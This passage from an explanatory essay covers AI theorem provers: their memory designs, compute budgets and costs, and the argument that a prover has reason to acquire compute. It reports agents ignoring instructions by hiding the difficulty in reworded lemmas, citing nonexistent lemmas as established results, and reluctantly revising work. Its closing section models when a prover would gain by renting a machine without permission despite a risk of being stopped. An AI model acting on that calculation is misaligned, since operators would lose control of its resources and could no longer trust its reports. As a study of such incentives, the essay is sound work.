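With no memory, the model proved only about 5% of the problems in 20 tries each. Showing it the last attempt produced the largest improvement of any change in the study. The history and the notes each improved results further. With the notes, the model proved 7% more theorems than with the history, at a 20% lower total cost, or 10% lower for an equal number of attempts. Results with the notes also varied half as much from run to run, but Requena and colleagues ran each design only twice, so neither that figure nor the 7%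 is very reliable.

Memory seems to help mostly by preventing repeated mistakes in Lean. The full system made 53% fewer errors from nonexistent names and 26% fewer syntax errors than the version that was given only its last attempt. The number of attempts that got as far as unsolved goals hardly changed. The full system also had search tools, which account for part of the drop in errors.

With notes, search, more thinking time and up to 50 attempts per problem, AxProverBase proved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench. It proved 98%, 66% and 24% of the problems in the three FATE algebra sets, from easiest to hardest, and 59% of those in LeanCat, a category theory set. These scores are for the whole system, and it is unknown how much the notes contributed.

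The paper gives a worked example of such notes. The task is to prove that if ab = −ba in a ring, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². The prover's first attempt used `ring`, which assumes that ab = ba, and Lean rejected it. The note-writing model identified that assumption as the cause, and the prover's second attempt avoided `ring` and succeeded.

Requena and colleagues had instructed the note-writing model to stick to facts and not propose strategies, but it wrote that expanding the squares by hand was "required" and listed the lemmas to use. Lean's output showed only that some tactics had failed, and the model inferred the rest. The advice was good in this case, but in a longer run a bad inference could steer every later attempt away from a method that would have worked. The experiment can't show how often this happens over several days, since AxProverBase used an average of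 only 1.4 million tokens per problem on PutnamBench.

### A cheap scout and an expensive prover

The project of Lu and colleagues was much longer. Over almost five months, their agents formalized part of the theory of matrix-product states, which physicists use to describe quantum particles in a chain. Such a description consists of a few matrices, A⁰, A¹ and so on, and different sets of matrices can describe the same states. The fundamental theorem says when this happens. Two sets in a certain standard form give the same state for every length of chain exactly when there is an invertible matrix X with

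Bⁱ = X Aⁱ X⁻¹ for every i.

The agents wrote a library of about 227,000 lines of Lean, of which the theorem takes up roughly a quarter. The recorded model calls cost $20,206.

The agents' persistent memory grew to about 450 text files. Around 80 are progress reports, 60 are plans and scouting memos, and 15 record errors or counterexamples to statements the agents had believed. Agents find files by name and keyword. Up to ten files can be pinned, and all agents are instructed to consult these at the start of a session. Occasionally an agent condenses the session notes into lasting lessons, usually at the human supervisor's request.

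For difficult proofs, the agents often passed on information in this way:

1. A scout, running on an inexpensive model, searches Mathlib for results that might help.
2. The scout writes a memo with the exact theorem statements and saves it to persistent memory.
3. The orchestrator reads the memo and decides whether the approach is feasible.
4. If it is, the orchestrator starts a prover on a more capable model and puts the memo in its context as read-only text.

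The prover has no access to the orchestrator's conversation, so its background information comes from the memo and any other files and instructions it receives. Scout calls cost about $4 on average and prover calls about $8, so a scout call pays for itself if it saves half a prover call. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much scouting saved, but they report that finding the right Mathlib lemma was often the most useful step.

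Scouts also make mistakes, and some proposed lemmas that did not fit the goal. The prover can catch this by looking up a lemma's full statement in Lean, but Lean can't check whether the memo's overall plan is good.

### Proofs that compile but prove too little

Some of the project's most serious mistakes were in the checked files. In the first round, the agents proved a version of the fundamental theorem with an extra assumption. Each set of matrices has an associated map, the transfer operator. Rescaling the matrices can make this map preserve either the identity matrix or the trace, but for most sets it can't do both at once. The agents assumed both, which made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a small class of cases.

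Every proof compiled and the theorem was true, but it wasn't the intended theorem. By the time the supervisor pointed this out, the agents had built many lemmas on the assumption and had to reorganize much of the earlier work.

A similar mistake involved a factor that appears when the same block of matrices occurs several times. The agents had treated this factor as if it settled down to a nonzero limit for long chains. But with two copies whose weights are 1 and −1, the factor for a chain of length N is

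1ᴺ + (−1)ᴺ,

which is 2 when N is even and 0 when N is odd. It never settles down, so their proof did not cover this case.

The supervisor found such problems by reading a blueprint, a 150-page account of the mathematics in ordinary language with links to the Lean code. The supervisor did six rounds of review with help from separate review agents, and they found 10 to 30 issues in each round. The supervisor explained what was wrong with a statement and left the agents to fix it. Lu and colleagues write that the agents removed the outdated versions "somewhat reluctantly".

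Checking a lemma establishes that it is true, but a later session still has to rely on the unchecked assumption that it is relevant. Files can make a wrong choice harder to undo than notes can, because each new proof that cites a lemma adds to the work of replacing it.

### What Rethlas gave to Archon

In the system that Ju and colleagues describe, separate programs handle text and checked files. They gave it a problem from the mathematician D. D. Anderson, who asked in 2014 whether every weakly quasi-complete Noetherian local ring is quasi-complete. A Noetherian local ring has a single maximal ideal m. It is quasi-complete if, for every decreasing sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … with intersection A and every k, some Aₛ lies inside A + mᵏ. It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds whenever A = 0.

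Rethlas has a working memory where it stores examples, counterexamples and plans, and which it can search later. In a run that found a counterexample, it began with three plans, two of which failed. Remembering the failed plans was still useful, because while working on them Rethlas had come across a theorem by a mathematician named Jensen about which rings can arise in a certain construction. The theorem led to a fourth plan, based on a specific ring, which produced the counterexample.

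Rethlas passed Archon a text file containing the steps of the proof and the theorems it cited. Rethlas's verification agent had accepted the proof, but that agent is also a language model. Archon turned the file into about 19,000 lines of Lean, including results from six other papers, and filled in steps that Rethlas had left out. It could call Rethlas again for harder questions.

To stop Archon from repeating dead ends during the 80 hours, Ju and colleagues shortened its sessions and had the agents log a summary at the end of each one. A Review Agent then compared the latest sessions, because a stall is visible only across several. The Review Agent couldn't change proofs, but the Plan Agent used its findings to change strategy.

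The paper describes the whole process as having "essentially no human intervention". This was accurate for the mathematics during the formalization, since people only fetched papers. Before and after the formalization, they also chose the problem, prepared reference papers with the agents' help, told the Plan Agent to follow the references where these seemed trustworthy, and reviewed the short statement that Comparator checked the result against.

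Ju and colleagues also tested the effect of human help. When three gaps remained, they made two copies of the project. In one, a person gave Archon a written outline of a proof, and Archon finished in 2 hours and 12 minutes. In the other, Archon finished without help but took 3 hours and 43 minutes, about 70% longer. A single pair of runs is weak evidence for the size of the effect. When given the outline, Archon continued with the approach it had already been developing and took only a few intermediate results from the outline.

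*On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about eight more problems. According to the paper, Rethlas wrote the proofs "with no human intervention", and human experts checked them afterwards. In both papers, the phrase covers producing the proof, but not choosing the problem or deciding whether to believe the answer.

### One agent or a series of agents

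A run with persistent memory could be seen as one agent with a lasting aim or as a series of short agents that read the same notes. The tensor network project fits both descriptions. It pursued one theorem for months, as a single agent might, but many separate sessions did the work, using models from four companies. Newer models replaced older ones along the way, and only the files and the supervisor lasted throughout.

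The two readings lead to different predictions about unfinished aims. Suppose a session ends while it is trying to get a second machine for its search, and a person deletes the note about it. If the run is a series of short agents, the next session won't have the aim unless the same circumstances lead to it again. The aim should survive the loss of a single note if the run is one agent with a lasting aim.

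Fixed weights limit how different these can be. A model's behaviour depends only on its context and what it finds through its tools, so an aim can last only if something in the text, files or running processes brings it back. To test whether the aim survives outside the note, one could delete the note and compare the next session with a fresh run that has the same problem and proved lemmas but none of the other files. If the old run returns to the second machine more often, traces of the aim remain somewhere else, perhaps in a half-written script.

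The documented runs give some support to each reading. Archon mostly regained its persistence when given a fresh context, as one would expect of a series of short agents. The extra assumption in the tensor network project behaved more like a lasting aim, because it was built into so many lemmas that deleting a note about it would have changed little.

The scaffold usually repeats a run's main goal, so that goal doesn't depend on memory. AxProverBase's prompt, for example, includes the instruction "NEVER give up" on every attempt. Smaller aims do depend on memory, and some scaffolds deliberately preserve them. Lu and colleagues' session notes list unfinished steps, and their orchestrator has instructions to check for unfinished work before a session closes.

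On the series reading, an aim can also be passed on without its limits. One session might note "get a second machine, but ask the operator first", and a later summary might shorten this to "get a second machine". The next session would then have no way of knowing that there had been a condition. A single agent with a reliable memory would remember both the aim and the condition. The series reading is therefore more useful for text memory, because it shows the need to check that the notes keep restrictions as well as tasks.

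The idea of one lasting agent fits best when memory is stored in weights, since a tendency strengthened by training would survive the deletion of every note. AlphaProof and Aristotle used such training to find proofs, and their searches had no moves for obtaining machines. If a system with a shell trained itself during a run, and extra machines led to more proofs, the training could strengthen a habit of getting more machines. Archon and the tensor network agents had shells, but they kept their memory in text and files, where a person could find an unfinished goal and remove it.

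## How compute budgets are set and spent

A run ends when it finds a proof or reaches a limit, and on hard problems it usually reaches a limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried 68 open problems and solved two, and that its other 66 attempts ran out of budget. How much extra compute would help at that point depends on which limit the system has hit and how much further spending improves its chances.

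### Kinds of budget

Operators limit runs by time, tokens, money or number of attempts.

Harmonic now offers Aristotle as an agent. According to Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct*, it can start from a problem in English or edit files directly inside a user's Lean project. The news article *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Touts Autonomous Mathematician as Harmonic Unveils Aristotle Agent* reports Harmonic's claim that the agent can work for up to 24 hours without assistance. The user can then start another session on the same files, but more hours may not be enough. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole research papers into Lean, reports that Aristotle failed on both test papers after tens of hours.

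Other budgets limit tokens and attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which covers another set of unsolved problems, allows each model a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. Neither figure translates easily into cost, a problem that a limit in dollars avoids. Moalla and colleagues point out that an output token can cost up to 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has stored from an earlier call. Developers also count attempts differently. One attempt by Goedel-Architect may include 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by AxProverBase may include 50 rounds of proving and feedback.

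Lean has a budget of its own. While it processes a theorem, it counts heartbeats, which measure how often the work requests memory (one heartbeat is a thousand small requests). By default, Lean stops with an error after 200,000. It counts requests instead of seconds so that the result does not depend on the speed of the machine. An author can raise the limit with one line above the theorem:

```
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
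theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by ring
```

Setting Lean's `maxHeartbeats` option to 0 removes the limit on computation per command. A prover that writes Lean files can therefore give itself more compute for a slow proof, as mathematicians do. The operator can still cap the Lean process from outside.

The scaffold usually enforces the other limits, where the model cannot change them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) gives pseudocode for a Google DeepMind prover whose main loop continues only while a function called `within_budget` returns true. The model edits a Lean file inside that loop and has no tool that could change the function.

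| Budget | Who sets it | Can the system change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | The operator or the company that runs the service | No |
| Tokens | The operator | No, but the model influences how many each step uses |
| Money | The operator | No, but the model may choose cheaper or more expensive steps |
| Attempts | The operator | No, though some scaffolds let the model start subagents |
| Heartbeats | Lean by default, or the author of the file | Yes, unless the scaffold forbids it |

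The "no" entries apply when the agent's tools can't reach the program that enforces the limit. An agent with a shell on the same machine might be able to reach it.

### The success curve

The success curve p(b) is the probability that a run finds a proof by the time it has spent a budget b. A simple model of it is

p(b) = 1 − exp(−b/τ),

where τ measures how difficult the problem is for this system.

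The formula assumes independent attempts that each cost c and have the same small chance q of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about exp(−qn). A budget b pays for n = b/c attempts, so the chance of at least one success is about 1 − exp(−b/τ), with τ = c/q. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, τ is $200, which is also the average cost of finding a proof. A budget of $200 then gives a 63% chance of success, $400 gives 86% and $600 gives 95%.

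The second $200 adds less to the chance of success than the first, but only for someone planning the run in advance. Under the model, if a run has already spent $400 without finding a proof, the next $200 has a 63% chance of finding one, the same as the first $200 had. So if the first dollar was worth spending, each later dollar is also worth spending until the run finds a proof.

This changes when nobody knows τ. Suppose τ is $100 for half of all problems and $10,000 for the other half. At the start, $100 buys a 32% chance of a proof. After $300 without success, the problem is very probably one with the higher τ, and the next $100 buys only a 4% chance. Because failure is evidence that a problem is hard, a given amount of compute is usually less likely to produce a proof after repeated failures than at the start.

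Real searches also depart from the formula because their attempts are neither uniform nor independent. A run can spend a long time on a dead end, during which its chance of success is close to zero. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined failed searches, they found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, despite explicit instructions not to. In other cases the agent relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as established results in the literature.

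Separate attempts by one model can also all fail for the same reason. After h1's sixteen Lean timeouts on Erdős problem 125, for instance, a seventeenth attempt would probably have done no better. If a statement is false, p(b) is zero at any budget, unless the operator also accepts a disproof. A few statements may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

A run that finds the right idea still needs enough compute to write the proof down. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, another Erdős problem, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depends on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain. For a problem like this, p(b) is practically zero until the budget is large enough to write out the proof.

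The value of τ depends on the system as well as the problem. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 100 formalized research problems with known solutions. It solved 66 with Gemini 3.1 Pro under a cap of $25 per problem, and as many with GPT-5.6 Sol under a cap of less than $9.

### Google DeepMind's cost per problem

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported a search on a much larger scale. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, tried all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then available in Formal Conjectures, a public library of conjectures written in Lean, and solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database that anyone can contribute to.

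The nine Erdős statements come from seven problems, some of which have several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. In two others, the system proved only some parts or a variant, and the main problem remains open.

The team used its full agent for these searches. A cheaper model ranks the partial proofs in the agent's population, and the agent uses a formula similar to Aristotle's to choose which one to develop next. The agent can also send subgoals to AlphaProof. Each episode allows up to 90 edits and five AlphaProof calls, and a search stops after 3,000 episodes.

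The team's basic agent has none of this. It is a simple loop like h1, and several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything.

The basic agent also solved all nine statements when the team later tried it on them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favours the full agent because it covers only statements that the full agent had already solved, which leaves out any that only the basic agent could have solved.

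The paper gives the cost as "a few hundred dollars per problem", which is a cost per solution. For the basic agent, Tsoukalas and colleagues grouped attempts and, when any attempt in a group found a proof, added up what the whole group had spent by then. The figure therefore includes failed attempts that ran alongside a successful one but leaves out groups that found nothing. They acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of searching all 353 statements to find the solvable ones.

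That omission makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that every search had cost $300. The cost per solved statement would then be

353 × $300 / 9 ≈ $11,800.

The true figure may be higher, since the unsuccessful searches ran all the way to the episode limit.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, provides enough data to estimate the same difference for the 492 OEIS conjectures. He gave ordinary language models a simple loop with a shell, a text editor and a cap of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, at an average of $10 for each success. If the other 345 attempts all used their full $50, the total was

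147 × $10 + 345 × $50 = $18,720,

or about $127 per resolved conjecture. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved far fewer, at a similar cost per success, but it used a model released about three months before Opus 4.8, so the gap does not show which design is better.

Adamczewski also found that each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly ten percentage points to the success rate, with no clear plateau up to $200. At that cap, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44 of 100 randomly sampled conjectures.

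A straight line of this kind can arise even if every problem follows the exponential curve. Most problems with a τ well below the budget get solved, and most with a τ well above it don't. If as many problems have a τ between $10 and $100 as between $100 and $1,000, each tenfold increase in the budget solves about the same number of additional problems. But each increase also costs ten times as much as the last. Raising the cap from $20 to $200 costs up to $180 more per unsolved conjecture, and raising it from $200 to $2,000 costs up to $1,800 more for about the same gain.

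The curve is only an estimate of what agents would achieve under smaller caps. Adamczewski's agents have a tool that reports their remaining budget, so an agent given $200 may spend its first $50 differently from one given only $50.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, instead chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

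GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved nothing. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
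| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems, so the additional $200,000 produced three more solutions at about $67,000 each. A more careful plan would have cost less, because some of the money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again.

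A pricing mistake gives some evidence about the effect of longer attempts. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's scaffold used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts meant to stop at $300 continued until they had cost between $545 and $572. In the extra time, Astra disproved problem 1, a 1931 question about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the official score because it cost $405. The longer limit raised the number of solutions from two to three in the same set of attempts, but one extra solution is too little to estimate a trend.

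The repeated attempts do not fit the simple exponential model well. The four proofs of problem 126 cost $211 on average. If τ were $211, about half of all runs would finish for less than $150, but none of the four did. Under the model, that would happen about 6% of the time, so it is weak evidence that a proof of this problem has a minimum cost.

At the other extreme, Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. If each attempt had independently had a 2% chance of success, Astra would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one. Most of the additional money therefore probably went to problems this agent had almost no chance of solving at these budgets.

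By 29 October, however, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. It is unknown how much of the difference in results came from more compute and how much from a better model.

Larger budgets led to more solutions in both of Epoch AI's studies, but the average return poorly predicts the result of any particular run. A few hundred dollars was enough to solve problem 74 every time. On most of the other problems, a run that had spent $300 without finding a proof was unlikely to find one with another $300.

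### Long attempts and repeated attempts

An operator with money left can extend the current attempt or start a new one. Extending an attempt keeps its lemmas and notes, but starting again can escape a dead end. Moalla and colleagues compared the two on the five Erdős problems where h1 had an 82.5% success rate. Including the cost of failures, single long attempts reached that rate for $138 on average. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

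Longer reasoning can also reduce costs. On 100 Putnam problems, h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at $20.63 each when the model reasoned briefly at each step. With longer reasoning, it solved 99 at $5.34 each because it needed far fewer attempts to compile a proof.

### An agent that decides when to start over

Most scaffolds divide a budget by fixed rules, as Seed-Prover's settings do. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built an agent that uses its failed attempts to decide whether to continue. It works as follows:

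1. A general language model writes a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas.
2. A second model translates the lemma statements into Lean.
3. A prover model tries to prove the main theorem, with the lemmas as temporary axioms.
4. If it succeeds, the agent tries to prove each lemma that the proof used, along with any further lemmas those proofs need.
5. Whenever two attempts at the same theorem or lemma have failed, a small program called the router decides whether to try again. It decides again after each further failure.
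6. If the router stops, the agent discards the whole breakdown and writes a new one. When it has used up its allowance of breakdowns, it gives up on the problem.

The router estimates the chance q that the next attempt will succeed and the number of tokens c that it will use. It then calculates

u = q − λc

and continues only if u is positive. Here λ is a price on compute, expressed as the chance of success that one token must buy. Suppose λ is one in a million and attempts have used 20,000 tokens on average. The price of another attempt is then 0.02. If the router estimates a 5% chance of success, u is 0.03 and the agent tries again. If later failures lower the estimate to 1%, u is −0.01 and the agent starts over with a new breakdown.

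The estimate of c is the average length of the earlier attempts. For q, the router uses logistic regression, a standard method that turns several measurements into a probability. The measurements are the number of attempts so far, how similar the failed proofs are to each other, and the share of Lean's error messages that are distinct. Very different proofs may be a sign that the model is not converging on an approach, and a prover that keeps getting the same error may be stuck.

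Rögnvaldsson and colleagues trained the router on 42 PutnamBench problems and tested it on 43 others. Averaged over a range of budgets, it used 28.9% less compute than a fixed number of attempts to reach the same accuracy. With equal compute, its accuracy was 7.9% better. In one comparison, the router solved 43.6% of the problems with 28.4% less compute than a fixed number of attempts, which solved 44.0%.

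A router that used only the number of attempts still saved 13.1%. This fits the earlier example with two kinds of problems, where each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. The content of the failures accounts for the rest of the saving. With the true probability of success for each theorem or lemma, the same kind of router would have saved 62.0%, so better estimates could save much more.

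The test was small and used only problems that a larger version of the prover model had reportedly solved. The router therefore learned to recognize hard lemmas within provable problems. Open conjectures provide few successful searches to learn from, so the router's estimates could be much worse on them. The cost figures also exclude the time Lean takes to check proofs.

### Dividing a budget and enlarging it

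Like Aristotle's model, the router only divides compute that the operator has already granted. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues also chose λ, which sets how much compute a proof is worth, so the system does not decide this itself.

An agent that can estimate the value of continuing a search already has the main quantity it would need to put a value on more compute. If another attempt has a 5% chance of success, permission to make it is worth 5% of the value of a proof. An agent that has just reached its limit could use that number to decide whether to ask for an extension, or whether to get more compute without asking.

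An agent would also need a way to get more compute. The agents in FrontierMath Erdős had a full shell, could start subagents, and had a tool that reported their remaining time and tokens, so they could tell when they were running out. But they worked in a container without network access, so they could not rent a server or log in to another machine. Unless they broke out of the container, everything they did in the shell used compute they already had.

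An agent that could acquire more compute might not be disposed to do so. Developers of provers have often had the problem that models stop too soon. Moalla and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 100 FATE-X problems. It solved 63 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, 73 when it also had h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself, which restarts the model after every rejected proof. Part of the gap between 73 and 83 arose because the model in Claude Code could stop without checking its proof or give up after a rejection. In the prompt for their full agent, Tsoukalas and colleagues tell the model that it must use its many tool calls "exhaustively", so an agent that uses its whole budget under such a prompt is following instructions.

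This is only weak evidence that a prover would not take extra compute if it could. A model that gives up easily under one prompt may be very persistent under another, and the models in these experiments had no opportunity to obtain a machine.

A budget can also grow without the system doing anything, as when Harmonic's cloud service adds machines for Aristotle. In FrontierMath Erdős, wrong prices made Astra's budget tool show about $160 spent and $140 left when Astra had actually spent $300, and Astra paced its work by those figures.

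## The argument that proof search gives a reason to acquire compute

Researchers were discussing what a machine might do to get more compute long before any prover had a compute budget it could exhaust. Their standard example is a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### From Minsky's example to Bostrom's thesis

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, says that an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis might rationally turn the planet, including everyone on it, into computing resources. A leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credits the example to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Bostrom, writing after Minsky, gives a version in *Superintelligence* in which the machine converts the solar system. The machine isn't hostile to people in either version, but its goal doesn't include them and their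 atoms would be useful in a computer.

Bostrom's earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the reasoning behind the story. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about the digits of pi. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek some of the same means. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

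The argument for acquiring resources is that their value depends on what an agent can do with them, and an agent with advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Extra compute, for instance, would let it think faster and for longer. Technology also makes resources easier to acquire. Bostrom's example is a space probe that copies itself, so that one successful launch is enough to claim a large part of the universe. When acquiring resources takes so little effort, an agent has reason to keep doing it even if each addition helps only slightly.

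Even after finding the single proof it was asked for, a prover could use more compute to check that proof with one kernel after another. Bostrom considers a similar case, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. But each check removes less doubt than the one before, and Bostrom adds that the agent would continue only while no other action had a higher expected value. If checking had even a small downside, the agent would therefore stop at some point.

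Bostrom also limits the argument, since an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may do better to use what it has, and competitors may already hold everything within reach. Both limits matter for present systems, because today's provers have no self-copying probes and people own all the machines. But an agent with a shell and a working login can start a rented server in minutes with little effort, even if its operator gets a large bill.

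### Five premises

Bostrom's thesis is meant for agents whose goals nobody knows. People do know what a prover is for, which allows a more direct argument with five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by their effect on whether it finds a proof.
2. Some of the actions open to it would gain compute.
3. More compute raises the chance of finding a proof.
4. The run lasts long enough to repay the effort of getting more.
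5. No prohibition, penalty or risk of being stopped outweighs the gain.

If all five are true, getting more compute is better for the system than continuing with what it has, so the system will get more unless it finds an even better option.

The premise about how the system chooses describes an idealized agent with a single goal. People are not like that, and language models may not be either. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its drug trials. When he asked the model to imagine being a superintelligent computer with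 that goal and say whether it would consider doing this, it rejected the idea and gave moral reasons.

An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a model will do forty hours into a search, when its context is full of failed lemmas. The bank is also too easy a case, because robbing one is plainly wrong. Starting a job on an idle machine looks much like the rest of an agent's work, and a model with ordinary scruples might do it without realizing that it needed permission. The premise therefore doesn't have to be strictly true, as long as the proof weighs heavily in the model's choices and nothing else counts against the particular step.

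Whether any action gains compute depends on the scaffold. Aristotle's inner search, for example, can choose only tactics, so the argument fails there. Isolation is an effective way to keep an agent from acquiring compute, but it also cuts off resources that long projects use, such as the web search and outside models that Archon relied on. An agent that can message its operator can at least ask for more compute, and may get it.

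More compute raises a prover's estimated chance of success as long as the prover assigns some probability to the problem being solvable on a larger budget. Extra compute is useless if the statement is false or if every attempt fails for the same reason, but a prover can rarely establish that either is the case. Repeated failure lowers the probability without bringing it to zero, so the premise that more compute helps usually still holds, though the expected gain shrinks.

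Resources also take time to get, and a task may be over before they become useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead. The robot has a reason to survive, but only until it has fetched the coffee. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop technology or hoard resources, the milk would be late. Both cases resemble a proof search that lasts an hour. A search that lasts several days leaves much more time for extra compute to make up for the time spent acquiring it.

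Gallow also imagines an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi and would rather not interrupt its calculations to acquire anything. This example matters less for a prover if it cares about finding the proof and not about searching. By spending an hour away from the search, it then loses only the chance of success that the hour would have added.

The last premise concerns the drawbacks of pursuing compute, and much of the philosophical criticism is directed at it. Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few try to become billionaires because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction and also identifies a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Minsky's story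 depends on this stronger claim, but a prover could have a reason to rent one server without permission even if the claim is false.

Some defenders of the thesis reply that acquiring resources will have only small downsides for a very capable system. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small assumes something about what the agent wants. The operator of a prover has some control over the downsides, through penalties and the chance of stopping the run. A simple model gives an idea of how large the downsides would have to be.

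### When a second machine is worth the trouble

Suppose a prover is running on one machine. It could spend the first three hours obtaining a second machine, without doing any search in that time, and then search twice as fast. In a run of T hours, it would get through 2 × (T − 3) hours' worth of searching instead of T. The detour pays if

2 × (T − 3) > T,

which means that the run must be longer than six hours. More generally, if the setup takes s hours and multiplies the speed by k, it pays in runs longer than k × s / (k − 1) hours. With ten times the speed, the three hours pay for themselves in any run longer than 3 hours and 20 minutes.

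The success curve from the discussion of budgets turns this into a probability. Let τ be 100 hours of search on one machine, and let the run last 72 hours. The chance of a proof is then

without the second machine: 1 − exp(−72/100) ≈ 0.51,
with it: 1 − exp(−138/100) ≈ 0.75.

Now suppose there is a probability r that the operator notices and ends the run before it finds anything. The detour is still worthwhile if (1 − r) × 0.75 is greater than 0.51. With unrounded figures, this holds when r is below about 31%.

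The result depends heavily on how hard the problem is:

| τ | Chance of a proof on one machine | With the second machine | Gain | Highest risk of being stopped at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.9993 | Above 0.9999 | 0.0007 | Under 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 | About 31% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.0072 | 0.0137 | 0.0065 | About 48% |

On the easy problem, the prover would almost certainly succeed anyway, so even a tiny risk of being stopped is too much. On the very hard one, it has little to lose and can accept nearly even odds of being stopped, but it also has so little to gain that a small fixed penalty is enough to deter it. If acquiring the machine carried a penalty equal to 1% of the value of a proof, it would not be worthwhile at a τ of 10 or 10,000 hours, even with no risk of being stopped, but it would still be worthwhile at 100 hours. For a run of this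 length, the gain is greatest when τ is about 101 hours, so the incentive is strongest on problems that the prover has roughly even odds of solving without help.

The effect of a longer run is less obvious. This table keeps τ at 100 hours and changes the length:

| Length of run | Chance of a proof on one machine | With the second machine | Gain | Highest risk of being stopped at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
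| 6 hours | 0.06 | 0.06 | None | None |
| 24 hours | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.13 | About 38% |
| 72 hours | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 | About 31% |
| 240 hours | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 | About 8% |

A longer run gives the prover more time to benefit from the second machine, but also a better chance of finding the proof without it. The gain peaks at a run length of about 75 hours and then falls. Extending a run from three days to ten weakens the incentive to acquire a machine on this problem, but strengthens it on a problem with a τ of 10,000 hours, although it remains small there.

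The incentive also changes during a run. With less than six hours left, a second machine is no longer worth acquiring but more time still is, so the system has more reason to extend the run than to look for hardware. If τ is 100 hours, a prover with six hours left has about a 6% chance of finding a proof before the deadline, and another 24 hours would raise it to 26%.

The same model shows how much a prover differs from Minsky's machine. If the three hours of setup made the prover ten times as fast instead of twice as fast, its chance of success in the 72-hour run would be 0.999. All the other computers in the world could then add at most 0.001. When a prover can fully achieve its goal, it has less to gain from more compute as success becomes more likely. Only an extremely hard problem would make a planet's worth of hardware much more useful than ten machines.

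These figures are an illustration and do not describe any real system. They assume that:

- the system knows τ, and the success curve has the simple exponential form;
- the second machine exactly doubles the speed of the search, although in practice parallel workers often wait for each other or repeat the same mistakes;
- the setup always works, and no search goes on in the meantime;
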